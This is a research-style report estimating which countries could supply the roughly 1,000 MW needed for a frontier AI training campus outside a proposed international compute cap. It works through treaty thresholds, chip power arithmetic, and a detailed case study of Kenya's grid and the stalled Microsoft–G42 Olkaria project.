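# Which countries could physically host a gigawatt-scale AI training cluster

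## The question and the terms it needs

A gigawatt-scale AI training cluster is a campus of data centers that trains AI models and draws about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The largest campuses have now reached about that size. Training, the stage at which a model acquires its abilities, needs far more hardware in one place than running the finished model does. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards.

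Because training is so concentrated, governments that wanted to restrict AI would probably start there, and several research groups have drafted agreements that would cap training. An agreement binds only the states that sign it. If the United States, China and most other countries limited large training runs, a developer that wanted to continue could look for a country outside the agreement. Such a country would be a haven, meaning a host for AI computing that the agreement restricts elsewhere. Location matters because governments often claim jurisdiction over data centers on their soil (*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, 2025), although the operator's home government may claim it too.

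How serious the threat is depends on how many countries could host such a cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It estimates that a US–China pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. These estimates are based on how far behind other developers are. Whether those developers would also have enough electricity is a separate, physical question.

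Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO, and thinks every state able to house frontier development would probably end up signing. That is a reasonable hope if only a few states qualify, but much less so if thirty do. Barnett argues that diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might manage a few states that refuse to let others track their chips, but that limits could become infeasible if such states hold enough untracked chips. Barnett also raises the possibility that researchers could move to uncooperative states. Companies moving to escape a cap is still hypothetical, because no cap exists yet.

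A haven is different from a secret site, because a country that took in a gigawatt campus would almost certainly do so openly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW when nobody is trying to hide them, and a gigawatt campus is 100 times that size.

### Where agreement stands in December 2026

No international agreement limits the scale of AI training. The most prominent commitment is a voluntary American one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page pact on September 29, 2026, and that President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls,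 audits and board oversight.

Governments have agreed on less. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement doesn't cover training. In the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. Its four proposed guardrails cover human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use, but none would limit computing. World leaders at the United Nations called in September for pacing and coordination. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed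 the calls and asked for practical solutions.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. In the opinion article *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) supports the idea but argues that it would be symbolic at best if China, Europe and others followed different rules, which is the general form of the worry about havens.

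Researchers have gone much further than governments in proposing limits on computing. International proposals "remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but some already include treaty text and numerical limits. An early one, posted online as *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computing. Computing is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. A cap can limit the total FLOP in a training run or a cluster's speed in FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and forbid clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, or about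 10^15 FLOP per second.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set thresholds: the draft by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, which proposes a "Compute Pause Button"; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, or roughly a kilowatt each. At that rate, the caps can be converted into power demand, and a 1,000 MW campus could run about a million H100-equivalents.

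| Draft | Cap on one training run | Cap on cluster size | Power drawn at the cluster cap | Time for a 1,000 MW campus to reach the run cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents, outside monitored sites | about 0.016 MW | 17 minutes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | n/a | 3 hours |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | about 10 MW | 12 days |
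| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | about 100 MW | 12 days |

The last two columns are rough estimates. Real training runs get perhaps a third to a half of a chip's rated speed, which lengthens the times. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which shortens the times and lowers the power drawn at each cap.

Even so, all of these caps apply far below a gigawatt. A country that could power only 100 MW would fail the gigawatt test but could still host a breach of any of the four. The test shows only where a developer could keep training at the frontier, at the scale the leading companies use now.

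The gigawatt benchmark will also become outdated. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by between 3 and 60 times a year. At the slow end of that range, a model that takes a month to train on a gigawatt campus today would need only about a third of the campus for the same month-long run a year from now. The most capable models would also have improved by then, so a gigawatt is best read as the scale needed to keep up in late 2026.

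### Megawatts, firm capacity and the other power terms

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which something uses or supplies electricity, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures the amount. A campus drawing 1,000 MW uses 1,000 MWh in one hour and 8.76 million MWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), over the 8,760 hours of a year.

Confusing annual energy with continuous power makes countries that depend on seasonal rivers look like better hosts than they are. Suppose a hydropower country has 8.76 TWh to spare each year, all of it in six wet months. That matches the annual consumption of a 1 GW campus, but the country could run two such campuses in the wet half of the year and none in the dry half.

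Installed capacity is the rated output of all a country's power plants, whether or not they can run. Firm capacity is the output that grid operators can rely on in the hours and months when supply is tightest. Where demand peaks after sunset, a 100 MW solar farm without batteries adds 100 MW to installed capacity but about zero to firm capacity.

An imaginary country with 6,000 MW of installed capacity, 4,000 MW of it firm, illustrates the remaining supply terms. Its peak demand, the highest load its customers place on the grid during the year, is 3,000 MW. Its reserve margin, the firm capacity that planners keep above peak demand to cover breakdowns and forecast errors, is 15 percent of that peak, or 450 MW. Subtracting peak demand and the reserve margin from firm capacity leaves 550 MW. If the country has also signed firm contracts to export 100 MW and promised another 100 MW to a new smelter,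 its spare firm capacity is 350 MW. That is enough for about a third of a one-gigawatt campus, whereas simply subtracting peak demand from installed capacity would give 3,000 MW, enough for three campuses.

A campus's IT power is the electrical capacity of its computing hardware alone. Its facility power is what the site draws at its boundary, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, and is about 1.2 to 1.4 at peak for large AI sites. At a PUE of 1.25, a campus that draws 1,000 MW has 800 MW for computing. Companies and newspapers often give a campus's size without making clear which figure they mean, and the difference can be as large as the output of a mid-sized power plant.

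### The reference load and the four verdicts

This report tests every country against the same reference load of 1,000 MW of facility power, steady all year, which adds up to 8.76 TWh. The load is measured at the site boundary because that is the power a grid or an on-site plant has to deliver. Treating it as steady is a fair simplification for counting supply, because Koopmanschap and Barten describe the typical load of a computing facility as high and continuous, with little change between day and night. A host therefore cannot count on the campus to use less power in the evening, when homes use more.

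The result for each country is one of four verdicts:

- *Feasible now*: the country could power the reference load within about two years, from existing or nearly finished supply.
- *Feasible with dedicated power*: it could host the reference load in three to five years if someone builds new generation for it.
- *Feasible only below a gigawatt*: it could host tens or hundreds of megawatts but not the reference load.
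- *Notional*: a government, company or commentator has named it as a host, but it fails a physical test that money cannot fix within about five years.

The time limits leave enough time for construction. Finke puts the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale frontier data center at 12 months, and the fastest completed build of any frontier facility at around four months. These are best cases, in places with experienced builders and suppliers, but they suggest that the halls can be built in well under two years. The difference between the first verdict and the second is usually the time it takes to build power plants and transmission lines.

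A country is not rated above "notional" just because a project has been announced there. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal campus in Kenya that would eventually reach a gigawatt, and it has to meet the same numerical requirements as a site nobody has proposed.

### The order of the tests

The tests run in the order below, with electricity first because a shortage of it is generally the slowest to repair.

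1. Does the country have 1,000 MW of spare firm capacity, in its worst season as well as its best?
2. Can the transmission grid carry that much power to one site, and can it stay stable if the whole campus suddenly drops off?
3. If the answer to either of those is no, could the developer generate the power on site, most likely from gas?
4. Can the site get rid of nearly 1,000 MW of heat, given its climate and its water?
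5. Do fiber links of sufficient capacity reach the site, and can ships, aircraft and trucks bring in the chips, transformers and turbines?
6. Are there enough skilled workers to build the campus and keep it running, including those the country could bring in from abroad?

Failing a test does not always rule a country out. For example, on-site generation can make up for failing the first two tests, and foreign crews can make up for a small workforce. Other failures limit the size of the campus or add years to the project, which lowers the country's verdict by one level.

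All six tests are physical. They concern electricity, heat, cables, roads and people, and their results would be much the same whatever agreements governments had signed. Export controls, sanctions and the cost of capital are legal and financial limits, so they count here only where they stop equipment from arriving or running. A sanction that stops a turbine maker from sending spare parts, for example, may take the power plant out of service within a few years, and would then matter as much as a lack of cooling water.

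Both kinds of limit apply to chips. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would deny AI chips to states outside it, and if that worked completely, no haven could fill a campus, however much electricity it had. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is feasible, because one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all the advanced logic and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chips already in circulation are harder to track, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would remain unaccounted for even after much more tracing. A gigawatt campus of H100s would hold about that many. Gathering them all in one country would be very difficult, but it is not safe to assume that a haven would lack chips. The physical tests therefore suppose that a developer has them, except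 where a particular rule would plainly keep them from reaching the country.

This report treats the cost of capital the same way. High interest rates make a campus more expensive but don't stop it from running, so they count against a country only when lenders refuse altogether and nobody orders the turbines.

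## How much power a frontier training cluster needs

### From chips to megawatts

The power a campus draws depends on how many chips it holds and how much electricity each chip needs once it is part of a working machine. Take 100,000 H100s, the size at which SpaceX's Colossus 1 became the largest AI data center on record in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. The calculation has four steps:

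1. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. It shares a server with seven others, and the server also holds ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Switches and storage connect the servers. With its share of all this equipment, each H100 needs about 1.35 kilowatts.
2. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the IT power: 100,000 × 1.35 kW = 135 MW.
3. Multiplying by the PUE gives the facility power: 135 MW × 1.25 = 169 MW.
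4. Multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the annual energy, about 1.5 TWh if the campus never slows down.

Each H100 accounts for about 1.7 kW of the site's total power draw. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to estimate total facility power, which gives 1.75 kW per H100. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same ratio, with chips using about 40% of the power in AI data centers.

The reference load includes 800 MW of IT power, about what the city of San Diego draws on average. That is enough for about 590,000 H100s at 1.35 kW each.

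With newer chips, the same 800 MW supports more H100-equivalents each year. Epoch AI estimates about a million H100-equivalents and 824 MW of IT power in November 2026 at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the New Mexico campus by the end of 2028, on a planned 1,750 MW.

| Hardware | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in the reference load |
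|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.35 kW | 590,000 |
| Abilene, late 2026 | 0.82 kW | 970,000 |
| Stargate New Mexico, late 2028 (planned) | 0.34 kW | 2.3 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent fits the chips at Abilene once cooling and losses are included (0.82 kW × 1.25 = 1.03 kW). The rule underestimates the power that older hardware needs. A country that could get only H100s could run about 590,000 of them on a gigawatt, rather than the million the rule implies.

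### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second with about 946 MW, and Abilene is third with about 824 MW. All three have slightly more IT power than the reference load.

These are outside estimates. Epoch AI's researchers find candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and databases, then study each one with satellite images, permits and sometimes drone or thermal images. If they know the type and number of chips, they multiply the number by the server power per chip. This method is more reliable, but the chip count is often hard to get. Otherwise they estimate power from the cooling equipment visible on the site, since a building that has to shed more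 heat needs more chillers. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's true figure is therefore probably between 740 and 1,450 MW, and the 91 MW gap between it and Colossus 2 is too small to show which is larger.

The ranking also depends on whether power is measured at the IT equipment or at the site boundary. A grid operator would care about the boundary figure. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence about a site. With those defaults, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 MW at the boundary and Colossus 2 about 1,320 MW, which reverses their order.

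Capacity is an upper limit on a site's power draw, because not every chip runs at full power all the time. The reference load is therefore somewhat higher than a campus with exactly 800 MW of IT equipment would use in practice. Overestimating is safer when testing supply, because a host has to be able to meet peak demand.

The dataset is large but incomplete. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of the sites are in the United States, including the five with the largest planned size:

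| Site | Planned IT power | Expected completion | Facility power at a PUE of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 | 2,830 MW |
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 | 2,410 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 | 2,190 MW |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 | 2,040 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 | 1,910 MW |

The completion dates may slip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. In Epoch's June 2026 data, the site had only half of its million H100-equivalents in late May, with the other half due in November, so the forecast was probably about four months early.

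According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth factor of 2.3 a year. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, a factor of 3.3 a year. The ratio of these factors, 1.4, matches the 40% yearly improvement in chip efficiency that Epoch AI measures separately.

If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 MW of IT power by spring 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW, so on current plans growth is slowing to a doubling time closer to 16 months. Epoch AI lists planned sites only after construction has started, so a project that starts construction in the next few months could still narrow the gap.

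### How much power one training run needs

A one-gigawatt campus may not use all its power for a single training run, because large sites run many jobs at once and several companies may share them. Epoch AI lists SpaceX, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2.

The power for a single run follows from its size in FLOP and its length. Suppose a developer wants to spend 10^26 FLOP in 90 days:

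- Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster has to deliver 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 35% utilization each H100 delivers 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second.
- Dividing gives about 37,000 chips.
- At 1.35 kW each, they need about 50 MW of IT power, or 62 MW at the site boundary.

The 90-day run would use 6% of the reference load. Changing the assumptions changes that figure, but it stays well below the reference load. Finishing in 30 days would take three times the chips and 186 MW, while using the chips now at Abilene would cut the 90-day run to about 38 MW. Ninety days is a fairly ordinary length, since Epoch AI notes that many training runs now exceed 100 days.

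Companies rarely disclosed how much computation they used to train leading models, so until December 2026 it was hard to judge whether 10^26 FLOP was a lot or a little. That month Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. So a site of about 60 MW could have trained most of the year's Claude models, one at a time.

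In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing. The post cites Plan A, a proposal for managing AI development that would make new algorithms public on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. If 60 MW is sufficient, many more clusters are large enough to do so. The post also notes that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, so uncounted computing for that stage cannot explain the low number.

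In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov works with 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic's top line, and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model whose training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. Both figures are guesses. The same disclosure led Nesov to halve an earlier guess for the Claude Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. The table gives the power each size of run would need over 90 days.

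| Size of run | H100s needed | Facility power with H100s | Facility power with late-2026 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (ceiling for most 2026 Claude models) | 37,000 | 62 MW | 38 MW |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP (Nesov's figure for Fable 5) | 110,000 | 190 MW | 110 MW |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP (Nesov's guess for the next model) | 550,000 | 930 MW | 570 MW |

If the guess in the last row is right, a single run in 2027 could use more than half of the reference campus's power, or nearly all of it if the chips were H100s. The longer trend suggests that runs will reach this scale later. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI found that the power used by the largest runs had grown 2.2-fold a year and had passed 100 MW. Computing per run grew four- to fivefold a year, but power grew more slowly because each year chips became about 40% more efficient and runs became 26% to 50% longer. Poleg's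 *Frontier training power draw*, a chart built on Epoch AI's model database, still puts the largest run at over 100 MW in August 2026. At 2.2-fold growth a year, the largest run would go from 100 MW to a gigawatt in about three years.

The joint forecast is steeper, at 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs in 2030, partly because Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting much longer. The forecast predates Kaplan's disclosure, which suggests that outsiders had overestimated the computing used for at least some leading models. I therefore lean toward the low end of the forecast, or below it.

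Nesov thinks the better training methods that became available in 2026 may cut the compute needed by a factor of three, in which case a developer could match Fable 5 with 10^26 FLOP. That would still take a 60 MW site full of expensive chips, which is far below a gigawatt but well beyond what a small group could hide in a warehouse.

### What the rest of a gigawatt campus does

A single training run may need 60 or even 190 MW, but companies build 1,000 MW campuses because most of their computing goes to other work. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users.

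Before the main run, researchers test changes to a model's design, data or training method at smaller scale, discard most of them and combine the ones that work. The low computing figure for Claude models is largely due to these experiments. A developer with the 60 MW but none of this research would need considerably more than 10^26 FLOP to get the same result, or would have to obtain the methods some other way.

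*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a developer with the same staff but half the computing makes about 73% as much progress. The loss would be larger where AI agents do much of the research, because the agents run on the same chips.

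Some of the rest goes to producing training material. Developers use existing models to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to problems, to help train the next model. Reinforcement learning similarly requires the model to attempt a very large number of tasks, and it can make a model much more capable with the same initial training. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same score for predicting text after their initial training, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140.

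Serving users takes the rest and is the easiest part to move elsewhere. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative, not measured, breakdown of a single AI company's computing: 64% for research that makes models more capable, 19% for serving customers, 7% idle, and most of the remainder for safety classifiers and other research. At those shares, the reference load would include 640 MW for research and training and 190 MW for serving customers. A haven developer who did not need the revenue could shift the customers' share to research.

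A one-gigawatt reference campus with the chips now at Abilene would hold 970,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, so the campus would equal about a quarter or more of their total. Its developer would have roughly as much computing power as one leading lab had a year earlier.

### What 50, 200 and 1,000 MW would each allow

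The table repeats the calculation for three sizes of host, measured at the site boundary, assuming H100s at 35% utilization. Late-2026 chips would shorten a run by about 40%. The last column uses the formula in Tadepalli's post and assumes that each host has the same researchers and devotes the same share of its computing to research.

| Facility power | H100s | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run | Largest 90-day run | Software progress, relative to 1,000 MW |
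|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 30,000 | 112 days | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 26% |
| 200 MW | 119,000 | 28 days | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 48% |
| 1,000 MW | 590,000 | 6 days | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 100% |

A host with 50 MW could train one model the size of most 2026 Claude models in just under four months if the site did almost nothing else. It would suit a developer that already has good methods, such as a team that left a leading company, but it would be a poor place to develop new ones.

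A developer could run roughly a complete AI laboratory on 200 MW. A third of the site could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 84 days while the rest handled experiments and served users. If the developer used the whole site for one run, it could reach about the size that Nesov assumes for Fable 5. The developer would probably fall further behind the leaders over time, but a country rated "feasible only below a gigawatt" could still produce very capable models.

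Only the 1,000 MW host could attempt a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. With H100s, it would have to stop nearly all other work to do so, while late-2026 chips would leave about 430 MW for research. A gigawatt is therefore a reasonable threshold for keeping up with the leading companies through 2027, although training a single model like those they released in 2026 takes far less. By 2028 the threshold will be too low, since each of the five largest planned campuses would need roughly two to three times as much power.

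## Estimating how much firm power a country can spare

Spare firm capacity, the subject of the first test, comes from one line of arithmetic:

*spare firm capacity = (installed capacity × share available in the worst season) − peak demand − reserve margin − firm exports − loads already promised*

The share available differs so much between kinds of plant that it's best to multiply separately for hydropower, wind, gas and so on, then add the results. A country with at least 1,000 MW left passes the first test. A stricter test would require 1,150 MW, because with a 15% reserve margin the campus adds 150 MW to the reserve the grid needs.

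| Term | Where to look | How uncertain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | National regulator; the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the think tank Ember for comparisons between countries | Small, once it is clear which plants the figure counts |
| Share available in the worst season | Regulator's "effective capacity", grid operator's seasonal outlook, monthly generation data | Large; a careless figure can be wrong by half |
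| Peak demand | Utility or grid operator | A few percent, but too low wherever the utility rations power |
| Reserve margin | National power plans | A planner's choice, usually 15% of peak or more |
| Firm exports | Utility annual reports, power purchase agreements | Often large, because few contracts are public |
| Loads already promised | Connection queues, company announcements | Very large; many projects in a queue never get built |

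The IEA and Ember mostly publish annual energy data, which is useful for a first comparison but doesn't measure firm capacity. Ember's monthly figures, which cover many countries, are more helpful because they show how far hydropower output falls in the dry months.

### Capacity credit for hydro, wind and solar

A plant's capacity credit is the share of its rated output that planners can count on when supply is tightest. To calculate it, engineers simulate the grid over many years of weather and breakdowns and record how often demand exceeds supply. They then add the plant to the simulation and raise demand until shortages are as frequent as before. If a 100 MW wind farm allows demand to rise by 15 MW, its capacity credit is 15%. A cruder method averages the plant's output over the few hundred hours of highest demand.

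The credit depends on the grid as much as on the plant. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, credits solar farms with roughly a tenth of their rated capacity for 2026–27 and onshore wind with about 40%, because the hours when it is most likely to run short of power now fall in winter, often when it is dark. In Kenya, where demand peaks between 7 and 9 pm, solar without batteries earns no credit at any time of year.

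A high annual average from wind guarantees little firm power, as Kenya shows. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) cites regulator figures that wind farms produced 1,932 GWh in the year to June 2026, an average of 220 MW. That is about half of their rated capacity, which is excellent for wind. But they may produce almost nothing on a still evening, when the grid must still meet demand.

An estimate of hydropower needs two figures, peak output and sustained output. A dam with a full reservoir can run at its rated capacity for a few hours each evening, so most of that capacity counts toward meeting a short peak. It can't run at that level all day for months, because the river doesn't supply enough water. Kenya's dams can reach 810 MW but averaged about 395 MW in the second half of 2025, when rainfall was low. A training cluster draws power steadily, so the estimate should use the sustained figure. The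 gap between the two figures is even wider in Bhutan and Laos, which depend on seasonal rivers.

An annual energy surplus can overstate spare firm power in countries that don't rely mainly on hydropower, too. In 2024 France exported about 89 TWh more than it imported, as much energy as ten reference loads would use in a year, but it exported much of that in mild weather or in the middle of the night. French homes rely heavily on electric heating, so each degree drop in winter temperature raises demand by more than 2,000 MW, and the country may need imports on the coldest evenings.

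### Kenya, worked in full

In 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced plans for a data center campus at Olkaria, a geothermal field in Kenya's Rift Valley. The first phase was to draw 100 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center*.

Published figures for Kenya's installed capacity range from about 3,000 MW to almost 3,900 MW, depending on which plants they count. The national energy regulator EPRA's *Biannual Energy & Petroleum Statistics Report Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026) lists 3,193 MW on the grid in December 2025, of which 200 MW is imported and 2,993 MW comes from plants inside Kenya. Adding 630 MW that companies run for their own use and 46 MW on isolated local networks to the 3,193 MW gives 3,869 MW. The 3,840 MW in Global Finance's *Kenya’s Power Grid Limits Tech Growth* is evidently close to this wider count. A campus on the grid could not draw on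 a factory's own solar panels, so 3,193 MW is the right starting figure.

Kenya's peak demand is easier to establish, although it keeps rising. EPRA recorded 2,439 MW in December 2025, and the peak reached 2,444 MW in January. Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026) reports a record 2,549 MW on July 15, 2026. *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* (Kimani, 2026) puts the peak above 3,000 MW in 2025, but this does not fit EPRA's data and probably confuses demand with capacity.

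The step from installed to firm capacity matters most. The Conversation's *Why power blackouts are the new normal in Kenya* (2026) puts firm capacity at 2,495 MW. The regulator's table of effective capacity, meaning what each group of plants can actually reach, allows a check:

| Source | Effective capacity (MW) | Counted at the evening peak (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Geothermal | 876 | 876 |
| Hydropower | 810 | 810 |
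| Oil-fired and other thermal | 558 | 558 |
| Imports | 200 | 200 |
| Bioenergy | 2 | 2 |
| Wind | 426 | 49 |
| Solar | 210 | 0 |
| Total | 3,082 | 2,495 |

The 49 MW for wind is the amount needed to make the total match, but it implies a plausible capacity credit of 11%. The table's hydropower figure is on the high side. If drought cut the dams' output at the peak by a fifth, firm capacity would fall by another 162 MW.

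The rest is subtraction:

| Step | MW |
|---|---|
| Firm capacity | 2,495 |
| Peak demand, July 2026 | −2,549 |
| Reserve margin, 15% of peak | −382 |
| Firm exports | 0 |
| Loads already promised | −44 |
| Spare firm capacity | −480 |

The promised load is a 44 MW data center at Tatu City, near Nairobi, that the telecom company Airtel Africa is building through a subsidiary. Exports count as zero because Kenya's net sales to Tanzania, about 31 MW on average in late 2025, are largely Ethiopian power passing through. A new geothermal plant at Menengai has probably added tens of megawatts since December, too little to change the result.

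Kenya would need about 1,480 MW of new firm capacity to host the reference load, or 1,630 MW with a reserve for the campus. That is half the capacity now on its grid. Even the 100 MW first phase would have competed with homes for evening power.

The utility's own figures also show that Kenya lacks a proper reserve. Mwanaspoti's *Kenya risks electricity cuts as reserve shrinks to 3.3pc* (2026) reported in August that the reserve margin was below 3.3%, and said the IEA recommends 20% to 35%. A month later, Business Daily's *How Kenya teetered on the brink of widespread power rationing* reported that Kenya Power had put the margin for the year to June at minus 1.5%. The two figures are a little over 100 MW apart.

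Recorded peaks also understate how much power Kenyans would use if supply were sufficient. President William Ruto said in November 2025 that the utility was cutting power to some areas between 5 and 10 pm, and the recorded peak excludes demand from customers who are cut off.

Headline figures have overstated Kenya's spare power since at least 2021, when RTI International's *Power Africa in Kenya* found that the plants available from day to day left a surplus of 120 to 320 MW, not the 728 MW cited at the time. Thurber and Barasa (2024), in *The illusion of “excess capacity” in Kenya*, warned that the country was close to having too little reserve if only firm capacity was counted, and that the simpler measure could distort investment decisions. By early 2026, Kenya had a surplus of nearly 800 MW on paper but only 56 MW in practice, which the July peak then eliminated.

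### Why the Olkaria project stalled

According to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), Ruto told local leaders in Nairobi in the spring that switching on that one data center would mean cutting off "half the country".

"Half" is about right when measured by annual energy, which is the fairer comparison for a load that runs continuously. The reference load would use 8.76 TWh a year, or 56% of Kenya's total supply of about 15.7 TWh in the year to June 2026. The share is lower when measured by power, since a gigawatt is 31% of the country's installed grid capacity and 39% of its record peak.

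The companies' dispute with the government was about money. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (May 2026) reported that Microsoft and G42 had asked the state to pay for a set amount of capacity each year, and that talks broke down when it would not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* explains that the capacity was computing, which Kenyan public bodies would have bought. In power contracts, by contrast, a capacity payment goes to a plant for being ready to run. Semafor adds that Kenya's Treasury had already declined to approve the project's funding.

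The two accounts probably explain different stages. A payment dispute alone could stop the 100 MW first phase, which was small enough for new geothermal wells to supply in time. The electricity shortage would have stopped the full gigawatt even if the talks had succeeded. All of Kenya's geothermal plants produced 6.4 TWh in the year to June 2026, about three quarters of what the full campus would use.

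Officials say the project has not been dropped. John Tanui, the senior civil servant at the information ministry, told Bloomberg that talks were continuing and that the scale Microsoft wanted "still requires some structuring". Philip Thigo, the president's technology envoy, said Ruto was stressing the need for more energy, not announcing a suspension. Nothing had visibly changed by September, when a headline in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called it the company's "most stalled African project".

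*Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in August that another developer, Amaco Energy Group, plans a site that would not use the national grid. Unless a plan like that reaches a gigawatt, Kenya's rating, based on the numbers, is probably "feasible only below a gigawatt".

### How estimates go wrong

It is easy to count announced plants by mistake. Kenya's President Ruto wants 10,000 MW by 2030, and the state generating company has its own target of 5,500 MW (Gitonga, *KenGen's ambitious 5,500 MW plan to deal with rising demand for electricity*). Reaching 10,000 MW would take about 1,700 MW of new plant a year from now on. Yet The Conversation notes that Kenya connected no new plants in the four years before 2026, partly because of a moratorium that parliament lifted only in December 2025. A reasonable rule is to count a plant in full once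 it is running, to count it from its scheduled date if builders are on site and both fuel and a transmission line are secure, and otherwise to leave it out.

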